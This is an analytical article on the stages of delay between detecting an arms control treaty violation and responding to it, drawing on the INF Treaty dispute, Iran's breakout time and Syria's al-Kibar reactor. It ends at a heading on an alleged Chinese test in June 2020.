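# Stages of delay between detecting a treaty violation and an international response

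## What happens between detecting a violation and responding to it?

Arms control agreements are treaties that limit states' weapons or military activities, for example by capping deployed missiles or banning nuclear tests. Each party watches the others for breaches with satellites, radar and, under some treaties, inspectors. After detecting a breach, governments still have to satisfy themselves that the evidence is sound, agree that the conduct breaks the treaty, bring in other states, hear the accused state's response, and settle on a penalty or countermeasure. It usually takes months or years for any of this to change the violator's behavior.

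Detection is the first observation that suggests a violation, before anyone has confirmed it. The detection delay (D) runs from the start of the violation to detection, and the response delay (L) runs from detection until a measure takes effect that stops the violation or removes its benefit. Most of the literature is about D. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, observe that writers on noncompliance usually treat it as a matter of verification and say much less about counteraction.

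### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this question in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Diplomats were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate centered on how to detect secret ones. Iklé thought it neglected the response to a violation. He argued that if a government expects to prevent, evade or tolerate that response, even very good inspection will not deter it. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum Iklé wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1960, had already argued that detection deters only a violator who fears that the consequences will outweigh the gain.

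He then reviewed the possible consequences and found most of them weak. Public outrage around the world fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured state may drop them to serve a larger policy. Military measures can be restorative or punitive. Restorative measures, such as resuming its own tests, put the injured state back where it would have been without the treaty. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than before it cheated.

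Iklé doubted that restoration alone would deter violations, and a simple calculation shows why. Let G be the violator's gain from a successful violation, C its loss from a punished one, and p the chance that an effective response arrives in time. The violator's expected gain is (1 − p)G − pC. Purely restorative measures set C at zero, so the expected gain stays positive for every p below one. Iklé put it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The calculation leaves out the burden of cheating in secret, which can be considerable, but it explains why he wanted the injured state to be visibly ready for heavier defence spending and a sharper arms race.

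The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk fits his argument well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 the United States found one under construction some 700 km from the nearest border and not facing outward. American officials had thought such a violation very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. According to Koch and colleagues, the prospect of detection did not deter Soviet leaders, who assumed they could tolerate the American response.

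The same study also covers Germany under the Versailles Treaty, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. The other parties did not deter the violation in any of the four cases, and only the radar dispute ended both peacefully and in compliance. The study acknowledges that its sample consists entirely of violators, so it cannot show how many governments considered cheating and decided against it. Fear of a response did restrain Germany and Iraq to some degree.

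In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Brad Roberts (2001) asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held forty years later. Much had improved. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for the main treaties. Governments also had more practice with sanctions.

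But responding to a violation had also become harder. A laboratory that works with dangerous microbes may be entirely legal, so a violation there is harder to establish than a nuclear test, which either happens or does not. Iklé had pictured an injured government facing a violator while the public looked on. By 2001 the injured government also had to assemble a coalition, some of whose members had little to fear from the violation. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime in the offending state, and concluded that the problem had hardly changed even though the setting had changed fundamentally. Iklé's phrase was still in use in July 2014, when the House Armed Services Committee made it the subtitle of a hearing, *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2014), prompted by a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729.

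### Effective verification

American officials included the need for time to respond in their standard for judging treaties. During the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the United States could be highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and used the term "effective verification" instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the new term also covered militarily insignificant violations that might still call for a political response. In ratification hearings, the two standards turned out to be much the same.

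Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation in talks on intermediate-range missiles, gave the best-known account of the idea. In an address on 15 December 1987, he said that if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States wanted to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". The address is in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

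He was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed a week earlier, and he admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being detected, and without those things the missiles would have little military value. The standard therefore tolerates some undetected cheating, provided that the cheating is useless until it becomes visible. The definition of effective verification that has lasted requires a state to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

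*New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) lists leaving enough time for a response as one purpose of verification, but a state that has time to respond may still not do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that judging a treaty verifiable does not guarantee that the United States can or will act on a violation, and many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected it to do nothing because it lacked either the weapons or the will. A working paper from Deep Cuts, a German, Russian and American arms control commission, calls effective response probably the weakest part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

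### The five stages

Finding where delays occur requires dividing the response into stages. The Congressional Research Service (1982) distinguished monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, in which officials assess the data and decide how significant they are and what response they require. Its later report groups everything after the judgement of a violation, from a quiet diplomatic query to abandoning the treaty, under "resolution". That category is too broad for a study of delay, because allies, the accused state and international bodies all become involved at that point and each can delay the response. The division below gives each of them a separate stage.

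Analysts first confirm the intelligence. They check whether the observation is reliable, compare it with other sources and look for innocent explanations until they are confident in their assessment of what the other state is doing. New data can slow them down if it contradicts what they already have.

The assessment becomes a compliance finding once the government agrees on it internally. A compliance finding is the official judgement of a government or treaty body that a party has broken its obligations. Analysts may be confident that a state has built a certain object while ministries still disagree about whether the treaty forbids it, or whether the breach is worth a dispute. *Technology and politics*, a chapter on Cold War verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that a satellite photograph or a seismic record can at best identify a suspicious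 activity. The judgement of noncompliance is far more subjective and is influenced by the politics of the moment. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) described the United States as the only country that formally assesses how others keep their arms control obligations, so allies may well first learn of a violation from an American finding.

Consulting allies should produce a shared position on the evidence and on what to demand. Confronting the violator produces an answer, which may be an admission, a denial, an explanation or an offer to concede less than was demanded. Acting through institutions leads to a collective decision, such as a vote by a treaty's governing body to order an inspection or a Security Council resolution that imposes sanctions.

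Cases seldom go through these stages in order. A government may question the accused state before reaching a finding because the reply will help its analysts, and a plausible denial can lead officials to re-examine the intelligence. Allies with good satellites or agents of their own may take part from the first week. If international inspectors discover the violation, the case starts inside an institution. Some cases never reach one, since the injured state can change its own forces or leave the treaty without seeking anyone's approval.

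A decision does not end the response delay either. Sanctions need national laws and customs officers before they affect the violator, and a state that agrees to destroy a weapon still has to destroy it. Mikhail Gorbachev told President George H. W. Bush in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would destroy the Krasnoyarsk radar. More than two years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the site was largely but not completely dismantled. Koch and colleagues report that the Russians then got American consent to turn what was left into a furniture factory. The delay can also last indefinitely. When Hitler openly renounced the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles in 1935, the Allies only protested.

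### When a response comes in time

Let T be the time that a violation needs to pay off, counted from its start. A response denies the violator the benefit only if

D + L < T.

In the arithmetic of deterrence, p is the chance that this inequality holds and the measure works. Better satellites or more inspectors can shorten D, and better evidence may speed up the first stage of L, but the rest of L depends on governments.

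In this hypothetical case, a treaty bans a class of missile, and a state secretly begins to build and train a missile brigade that will be ready for use after 25 months, so T is 25. The table lists the stages of the other side's response in order.

| Step | What it produces | Length (months) | Months since the violation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | A first suspicious observation | 6 | 6 |
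| Confirming the intelligence | A confident assessment | 4 | 10 |
| Reaching agreement inside the government | A compliance finding | 5 | 15 |
| Consulting allies | A shared position | 3 | 18 |
| Confronting the violator | An answer from the accused | 4 | 22 |
| Acting through institutions | A collective decision | 2 | 24 |
| Carrying out the decision | A measure in effect | 2 | 26 |

Here D is 6 and L is 20, so the total is 26 months, which is one month too long. The collective decision comes a month before the brigade is ready, but the measure itself comes a month after.

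The response window is the period after a violation begins in which a compliance finding still leaves enough time to respond. In the same example, the steps after the finding take 11 months, so the window is 25 − 11 = 14 months. The finding came in month 15, one month too late. If the government had consulted its allies while its ministries were still arguing, L would have fallen to 17 months and the measure would have taken effect in month 23. Halving the detection delay to three months would also have brought the measure into effect in month 23.

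The inequality assumes that the violator gains the whole benefit on a single day, which makes it too strict for many violations. Their benefit comes gradually, so a late response can still take away part of it. An illegal radar, for example, is useful only while it stands. When the violator gains something that no one can later take back, T is a real deadline. The long argument over Iran's breakout time was about such a deadline. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so.

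Now suppose the violation pays off in nine months and the response still takes the improved 17 months. Detection on the first day would not help, because the response time alone (L) is nearly twice the time the violation takes to pay off (T). A covert training run, in which a state trains an AI model above an agreed limit and hides it from the other parties, could present this difficulty because it might last only months. Such a limit would prohibit states, and companies under their jurisdiction, from training any model with more than an agreed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. As of December 2026, no publicly known treaty contains such a limit.

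## How long have the stages taken in total?

In the case of Russia's violation of the INF Treaty, about eleven years passed between the first missile test and the American withdrawal. The public record is unusually complete, with a date for nearly every step. In 2015, during the dispute, American officials and their critics were arguing about whether one year would be enough to stop Iran from making a bomb. The comparison helps show how much of the INF delay came from a lack of urgency, because the missile alarmed few governments, while nearly all would have been alarmed by an Iranian rush to build a bomb.

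### The record of the 9M729

The treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The month of the first test is not public, so the first interval is a range. "Late 2011" counts as December.

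| Date | Event | Months since the previous event | Months since late 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests | – | – |
| Late 2011 | US officials tell Congress of their concern | 36–47 | 0 |
| May 2013 | US officials confront Russia | 17 | 17 |
| January 2014 | US officials brief NATO allies | 8 | 25 |
| July 2014 | The United States announces its finding | 6 | 31 |
| November 2016 | The treaty's commission meets | 28 | 59 |
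| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | 1 | 60 |
| December 2017 | The commission meets again | 12 | 72 |
| December 2018 | The United States gives Russia 60 days to comply | 12 | 84 |
| August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty | 8 | 92 |

The whole sequence lasted between 128 and 139 months. Accounts differ on when detection took place, and therefore on how much of that time was response delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had noticed Russian activities that raised concerns about compliance as early as 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, rejected that date at a hearing on 1 December 2015. She said that the administration had "no information or indication in 2008" of a violation and that the information emerged in 2011 (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *One Year Later*, 2016). By her account,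 American intelligence watched the tests for about three years without seeing anything that suggested a breach, so those years count as detection delay (D).

That leaves a response delay (L) of at least 92 months. The delay has no clear end, because Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile by late 2018 and did not give them up before the treaty lapsed. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, argued in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that Russia had wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it quietly built the missiles. Withdrawal did end that advantage, because from August 2019 the United States was free to build its own.

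The response took almost eight years in total. The stages did not follow the usual order, as American officials confronted Russia eight months before they briefed NATO and did both before their own government had reached a finding. Confirming the intelligence and agreeing on a finding took 31 months together, and the public dates do not show how long each took. The allies took 59 months from the first briefing to full agreement with the American view, which they declared only on 4 December 2018. The confrontation lasted 68 months, ending with a fruitless meeting in Geneva in January 2019. The two sessions of the treaty's commission were 13 months apart. These periods add up to 171 months, nearly twice the time that passed, because most of the stages overlapped for years.

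### How the tests hid the violation

Nitze had expected the United States to detect any test of a hidden missile. It saw the Russian tests but did not recognize them as tests of a banned missile.

The treaty allowed each side to test a sea-launched or air-launched missile from land, provided that it used a fixed launcher reserved for testing. According to Coats, Russia exploited this provision by first flying the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, as if the missile were meant for a ship or an aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, as if it were a permitted short-range weapon. Each kind of test looked lawful on its own, and only someone who knew that both used the same missile could see that Russia now had a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range. The design bureau, Novator, was working on similar cruise missiles at the time, and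 Russia tested permitted missiles from the same site, which also helped hide the violation.

Range was also difficult to establish. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. Cruise missiles change direction in flight and can stop well short of their maximum range, so a single flight is poor evidence of it. Analysts also need estimates of the missile's weight and fuel. The Congressional Research Service thought the United States probably could not have reached a confident judgement from one launch, or even a few.

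At the 2015 hearing, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the subcommittee on strategic forces, read out a newspaper interview in which Gottemoeller appeared to say that Russia had been testing a ground-launched missile since 2008. She replied that the newspaper was wrong. She said the tests began in 2008, but Russia could legitimately have been developing a new missile for ships or aircraft, and "we simply did not know until later in the test series" that this one was ground-launched.

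Gottemoeller had an interest in this explanation, since an earlier date would have embarrassed her administration. But Coats, who served a president of the other party, described the same deception three years later. His statement supports her account of why recognition was difficult, but it does not date the first mobile launch, so it does not confirm that recognition came in 2011. Analysts also had little control over the pace, because they could not connect the two kinds of test until Russia had carried out both.

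### From recognition to withdrawal

Gordon (2014) reported in *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty* that the US administration had concluded by the end of 2011 that Russia's tests were a compliance concern. American officials first raised the matter with Russia seventeen months later. The Russians replied that they had looked into it and considered the case closed.

NATO allies learned of Russia's missile tests in January 2014, at a meeting of the alliance's arms control committee. By then some members of Congress had known for well over a year and were pressing for a firmer response. According to the Atlantic Council's *US Disclosed to NATO that Russia is Testing New Missile*, seventeen Republican senators had proposed a law requiring the White House to report what intelligence it had shared with the allies. A State Department spokeswoman quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises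 INF Concerns With Russia* still referred only to a possible violation. The United States officially found a violation in July, and President Obama sent a letter to President Putin.

Russia denied the allegations, asked for more information and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself. American officials said they had given Russia more than enough to identify the missile, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. They first published its Russian designation, 9M729, in late November 2017. Russia admitted that the missile existed only then, 54 months after the first confrontation, and now claimed that its range was too short to break the treaty. Publishing such details can expose their sources, and Coats thought Russia kept asking for information partly to find out how the United States had caught it.

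The treaty's Special Verification Commission existed to handle such disputes, and either side could call a meeting without the other's consent. It had not met since 2000. When a member of Congress asked in December 2015 why the administration had not used it, Gottemoeller said she would gladly call a session if there were some sign that Russia would acknowledge the missile. Russia gave no such sign, but the United States called a session anyway, and the commission met in November 2016 without making progress. Russia deployed the missile the following month. A second session a year later also made no progress.

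The military response was slow to focus on the missile. In 2015 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told the same hearing that the department had chosen to answer Russia's behavior as a whole, including its seizure of Crimea, with more troops, equipment and air defense in Europe. Rogers feared that the response to the treaty violation would disappear into this larger effort. The Trump administration then spent most of 2017 on a review. On 8 December 2017, 41 months after the finding, it announced measures aimed at the violation itself. It would begin research on an American missile of the same class and impose economic penalties on the organizations that had developed the Russian one.

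The response moved much faster in late 2018. At the start of October, NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". On 20 October, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. By 4 December the allies stated the violation as a fact, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States replied that a display could not show how far the missile flew and that Russia would have to destroy it. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

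### Needed delay and chosen delay

Some of this time was needed delay, which officials could not have avoided with the evidence and people they had. Chosen delay is time they could have saved but did not, because they had other priorities or saw no hurry.

The length of the period before the finding is disputed. In February 2014 two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had held back the news to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the Senate was debating it. The Senate approved New START in December 2010, a year before officials briefed Congress on the missile, so the suspicion can be right only if officials had recognized the violation much earlier than they admitted. Gottemoeller denied it, saying that in 2010 officials did not know that the missile was anything but a permitted one. Someone in the intelligence agencies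 may have suspected more, but the public dates neither show this nor rule it out.

The debate over New START cannot explain the 17 months between late 2011 and May 2013, because it was already over. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, made a broader version of the charge at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2014. His sense, "and it is only a sense", was that the administration avoided the issue because the violation was inconvenient for its other arms control plans. The Congressional Research Service suggests that officials may have been waiting for more information and for time to analyze it. Both could be true. The 31 months before the finding are therefore an upper limit on the needed part of L, which may be much shorter.

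The period after July 2014 is easier to judge. The United States left the treaty 61 months later, and six of those months were the notice period the treaty required. The government had already reached its conclusion about the facts, and it could have given notice at any point during the other 55 months, which make up about 60 percent of L. Some of that time went into diplomacy, which takes time, but the Russian answer hardly changed.

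Officials had reasons to wait. America's allies wanted the treaty to survive. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador who testified alongside Rademaker, pointed out that leaving would free Russia to deploy missiles for which the United States had no counterpart. The Reagan administration had stayed in the ABM Treaty while it pressed Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Rademaker was much more critical of the administration, but he agreed that withdrawal would benefit Russia.

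The missile also did not seem very dangerous. In written answers before he became secretary of defense in early 2017, James Mattis said the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he thought it increased the risk to allies and that tolerating it could undermine other arms control agreements. McKeon had told Congress that American forces were sufficient for the time being and had plenty of cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. Gottemoeller found the program puzzling because Russia could cover the same targets with weapons the treaty allowed.

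In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued for patience, saying that exposure had already put Russia at a disadvantage because it could not go ahead freely without confirming its guilt to the world. Russia deployed the missile anyway a year later. That was 29 months after the finding, about three times as long as the United States later took to complete its withdrawal after announcing it. The United States therefore had time to threaten to leave before the deployment, though the threat might not have changed Russian plans and, if Rademaker was right, might have pleased Moscow.

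The speed of the response in late 2018 also suggests that governments had largely chosen their earlier pace. This evidence is limited because the allies had received almost five years of briefings by the time they agreed, and because a state can leave a treaty far more quickly than it can bring another state back into compliance.

### Was a year enough for Iran?

In the negotiations with Iran, where a violation would have been urgent from the first day, the United States and five other powers wanted an agreement that would lengthen Iran's breakout time. According to a critical analysis by FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, Secretary of State John Kerry promised to extend it from about two months to "a minimum of a year". Heinonen and Henderson write in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that Washington believed a year would leave time to detect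 noncompliance and then take diplomatic or military action.

In March 2015, three former officials argued in *The Washington Post* that a year was too short to detect that Iran had gone back on an agreement and act on it. They were Michael Hayden, who had directed the CIA, Ray Takeyh, who had worked at the State Department, and Olli Heinonen, who had run inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Endtime's *Former Top US Officials Say One-Year Not Enough Time to Stop Iran* described their view as closer to Israel's than to the Obama administration's.

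Heinonen put numbers on the stages in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from the same month. He began with breakout itself. Turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. One of Iran's basic centrifuges performs up to one unit a year. Press reports suggested that the agreement would leave Iran about 6,500 of them, so

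5,000 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 0.77 years,

or about nine months. If Iran could also use 500 kg of uranium that it had already partly enriched, Heinonen put the time at seven to eight months.

He then estimated how long the inspectors and the IAEA's Board of Governors would take. If Iran made no attempt to hide its activity, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the Board could refer the matter to the Security Council a week or two later. If Iran did hide it, inspectors would depend on samples of dust and other traces from the plants, which laboratories need at least two months to analyze. If a result was suspicious, inspectors would need a second set of samples. That set and Iran's explanations would take at least another month, even with priority treatment.

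| Step | Open dash | Concealed dash |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Up to 2 weeks | At least 2 months |
| Second samples and Iran's explanations | No figure | At least 1 month |
| Action by the Board | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Left from a breakout time of 7–8 months | 6–7 months | 3–4 months |
| Left from a breakout time of 12 months | About 11 months | 8–9 months at most |

Heinonen gave the Board's time only for an open dash, and the table assumes the same for a concealed one. He estimated that three or four months would be left in the concealed case, which he called extremely short. That figure appears to come from his breakout estimate of seven to eight months. If breakout took the full year that the administration was promising, the same steps would leave eight or nine months. His laboratory times therefore do not show that a year is too short, and any argument that it is must rest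 on less predictable delays. Heinonen wrote that Iran could use misunderstandings, or rival readings of the agreement, to drag the process out "for many months". He also warned that Iran might enrich uranium at a secret plant, in which case nobody can say how long detection would take.

The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes the political stages of delay. Governments would first have to agree that they had clear evidence of a violation, then that it was serious enough for a confrontation, and only then could they act. According to the article, each stage would be difficult because negotiators who had just celebrated an agreement would be reluctant to find it broken, and Iran preferred small steps to blatant ones. Similar disputes had already arisen under the interim agreement of 2013. When Iran fed gas into an advanced centrifuge,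 the United States told it to stop, but Iran insisted that the test was allowed. Experts also disagreed over whether Iran's illicit purchases for its Arak reactor violated the interim agreement or only UN sanctions.

The one-year breakout time was disputed. FPRI cites a calculation by the Institute for Science and International Security that 6,000 centrifuges and 500 kg of enriched uranium would give Iran a breakout time of one year. Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and the same stock. The final agreement, in July 2015, set stricter limits than either calculation assumed: 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kg of enriched uranium, which the administration said would produce the promised twelve months. Heinonen's method gives 5,000 ÷ 5,060, or almost exactly a year, if Iran starts with natural uranium. The permitted stock would shorten that somewhat, and centrifuges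 that performed below his upper figure would lengthen it.

International Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), published three weeks before the *Post* article, argued that it made little practical difference whether breakout took six, twelve or 24 months. In response to sceptics who expected ambiguous evidence and Western hesitation, it argued that making enough material for a bomb in a monitored plant would be too conspicuous for the evidence to stay ambiguous for long. American forces were already in the Persian Gulf, and air strikes could follow "in a matter of days". Iran would also need another six to 18 months to turn the material into a weapon.

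FPRI agreed that military action would be fast, allowing a few weeks for the strikes, but drew a more hawkish conclusion. It questioned the usual argument that a long breakout time leaves room for a peaceful solution, because it doubted that Iran would change its mind in the middle of a dash for a bomb. In an argument similar to Iklé's, it suggested that the prospect of a prompt attack would deter Iran better than the prospect of lengthy bargaining.

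Much of this disagreement is about what kind of response has to fit into the year. Air strikes need days or weeks once a leader has ordered them. Sanctions take much longer to hurt, and snapback sets a deadline only for restoring them. Crisis Group's "matter of days" also starts only after someone has confirmed the evidence and a president has decided to use force. FPRI itself described how awkward that decision could be. Iran's best chance was the underground plant at Fordow, which outsiders could stop most easily while Iran was still moving centrifuges back in. The evidence for acting would be weakest at that point, and other governments would probably not see moving equipment in breach of an agreement as a reason for war.

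### What urgency could change

In the missile case, governments that believed they had time to wait chose most of the delay after the finding, so the case does not show that the response to an urgent violation must take years. A government that expected a bomb within the year would hardly wait 28 months to call a meeting it had the right to call at any time. Heinonen assumes that inspectors would take about three months to find and confirm a concealed breach, whereas American officials in the missile case took 31 months to get from concern to finding.

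Governments may not recognize an urgent case when it arrives. After the United States left the agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in May 2019. Detection took no time because Iran told the inspectors in advance. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), the breakout time had fallen from twelve months to between three and six by June 2020. The steps were small and reversible, and Iran presented them as pressure for sanctions relief. The association accepted that Iran was not dashing for a bomb and that there was still time to influence its decisions. Even so, the breakout time, which was meant to allow for a response, had shrunk by at least half within 13 months.

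Urgency would also shorten necessary delays less than chosen ones. More satellites and analysts might have exposed the 9M729 sooner, but they could not have made Russia carry out its mobile tests earlier. The laboratories in Heinonen's estimate would still need two months for the first samples, and he already assumes that they would prioritize the second set when he allows one more month for it.

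## How does a suspicious signal become a confident intelligence assessment?

Confirmation starts with an anomaly, something analysts would not expect if the other state were keeping the treaty. It may be a building with no obvious purpose or a tremor near an old test site. Many anomalies have harmless causes, which people who expect a violation can easily overlook. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on who should judge compliance, Edward Ifft recalls that some people during the Cold War were "too willing to see nuclear explosions in earthquakes".

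Analysts begin by listing innocent explanations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for all American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to name the signs that would make each one more or less likely. Agencies use those signs to decide what to collect next. If a building might be a power station, for example, they look for power lines. Analysts then compare the new information with sources that could not easily have made the same mistake. Finally, they state how likely a violation is and how confident they are in that judgement.

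Collection can take years when it depends on what the other state does. Analysts could not identify the 9M729 missile, for example, until Russia had tested it in two different ways. Writing the assessment also takes time. For a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative American assessment, the agencies agree on the questions, recheck the sources and go through the draft line by line. According to ODNI's *Iran* (2007), the public summary of one such estimate, this process normally takes at least several months.

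### Why one check is not enough

Suppose an anomaly has a 5% chance of being a violation when analysts first notice it. Each check they run takes three weeks and flags 90% of violations and 10% of innocent cases. The table starts with 20,000 such anomalies, of which 1,000 are violations, and shows how many every check so far has flagged.

| Checks | Violations still flagged | Innocent cases still flagged | Chance of a violation | Weeks |
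|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,900 | 32% | 3 |
| 2 | 810 | 190 | 81% | 6 |
| 3 | 729 | 19 | 97% | 9 |

After one positive check, a flagged case is still more likely to be innocent, because innocent cases were far more common at the start. Each positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19 after one positive result, 81:19 after two and 729:19 after three. Three positive results therefore raise the chance of a violation from 5% to about 97%, but if the starting chance were 1%, they would raise it to only 88%.

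Near-certainty therefore takes nine weeks if every check comes back positive. About 27% of real violations fail at least one of the first three checks. A negative result divides the odds by nine, so analysts need an extra positive result to offset it. On average, a real violation needs 3.75 checks before the positive results outnumber the negative ones by three, which takes just over eleven weeks. Agencies could save time by running the checks at the same time, but they often need the first result to know where to look next.

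The calculation also assumes the checks are independent, meaning an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. If three reports all come from the same informant, they count as one check, so the chance of a violation is still 32% after nine weeks.

Partial dependence between checks is nearly as harmful. Suppose that half of the 1,900 innocent cases flagged by the first check are lookalikes, such as ordinary factories that resemble a banned one to every sensor. The second check flags all 950 lookalikes and about 50 of the other innocent cases. That leaves 810 violations and 1,000 innocent cases, so the chance that a flagged case is a violation is 45%, instead of the 81% that independent checks would give. A third check of the same kind lowers the chance to 43%, because it removes more violations than innocent cases. Improving it requires a different kind of check that can distinguish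 lookalikes from violations.

### Low, moderate and high confidence

The percentages in the table are likelihoods, for which ODNI prescribes standard terms. It calls 20–45% "unlikely", 80–95% "very likely" and 95–99% "almost certain", so the three checks would move the assessment through those terms in turn. Confidence, by contrast, describes how good the basis for the judgement is, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

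The 2007 estimate on Iran defines three levels of confidence. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid answer. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious doubts about the sources.

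A low-confidence judgement can still favor one explanation. In January 2025, CBS News reported, the CIA assessed with low confidence that COVID-19 more likely came from research than from nature. High confidence doesn't guarantee that a judgement is correct. In 2005, US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they judged, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003.

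National Intelligence University (2024), using information up to April 2019, found that intelligence agencies agreed on three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them. All of them mainly considered source quality, while some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Agencies seemed to default to "moderate" in most products.

### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

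On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. Seven months later, unnamed American officials explained to reporters how their agencies had identified it. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), describes in unusual detail how the assessment developed.

Information from 2001 pointed to dealings between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrians. After rereading older reports, analysts concluded that the dealings had probably begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they judged that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were working on or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. They then searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a place they called al-Kibar.

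The images were not enough to identify the building. The only good older picture showed it already complete on the outside, with no massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system to suggest a reactor. Syria had added a light roof and thin outer walls that hid the building's original shape.

Satellite images had shown where the building was but not what it contained. In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building, some of them from before Syria disguised it. They showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel under construction. The pattern of fuel and control-rod tubes on top of the vessel resembled that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Officials would not say who had taken the photographs. Because the photographs could in principle have been of some other place, analysts matched the windows, doors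 and holes in the walls with the satellite images. In one case they followed a duct from the reactor hall through a window and found the same duct in an image from above.

The agencies also tested innocent explanations. No power lines led from the building, so it was not meant to generate electricity, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The site lacked the turbines and fuel storage of an oil-fired power station and the pipes of an irrigation or water-treatment plant. Analysts considered and rejected the idea that Syria was hosting the reactor for North Korea.

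They then gave each conclusion its own confidence level. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that the two countries had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the strike, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and later events raised that confidence. They had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program.

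The officials believed the plutonium was for a weapon because they saw no other use for it. But a bomb also requires a weapon design and a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel. The agencies had found no such plant in the region and had not detected the other parts of a weapons program. Such gaps are common. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that making nuclear material requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a state can design and assemble a weapon in small laboratories.

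After the strike, Syria demolished what was left of the building, working partly at night and under tarpaulins, and buried the remains. The White House (2008) said this cover-up reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. At the briefing, an intelligence official said that the cover-up certainly did not weaken the case, but that the level of confidence about weapons had not changed.

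Confirmation took about four years if detection dates from 2003, when analysts first thought the dealings were nuclear, and one to two years if it dates from the discovery of the building. The agencies spent most of that time waiting for evidence from inside the building. They got it only months before early August 2007, by which time Syria had finished all the work visible from outside and the agencies had to assume that the reactor could start at any time.

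### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

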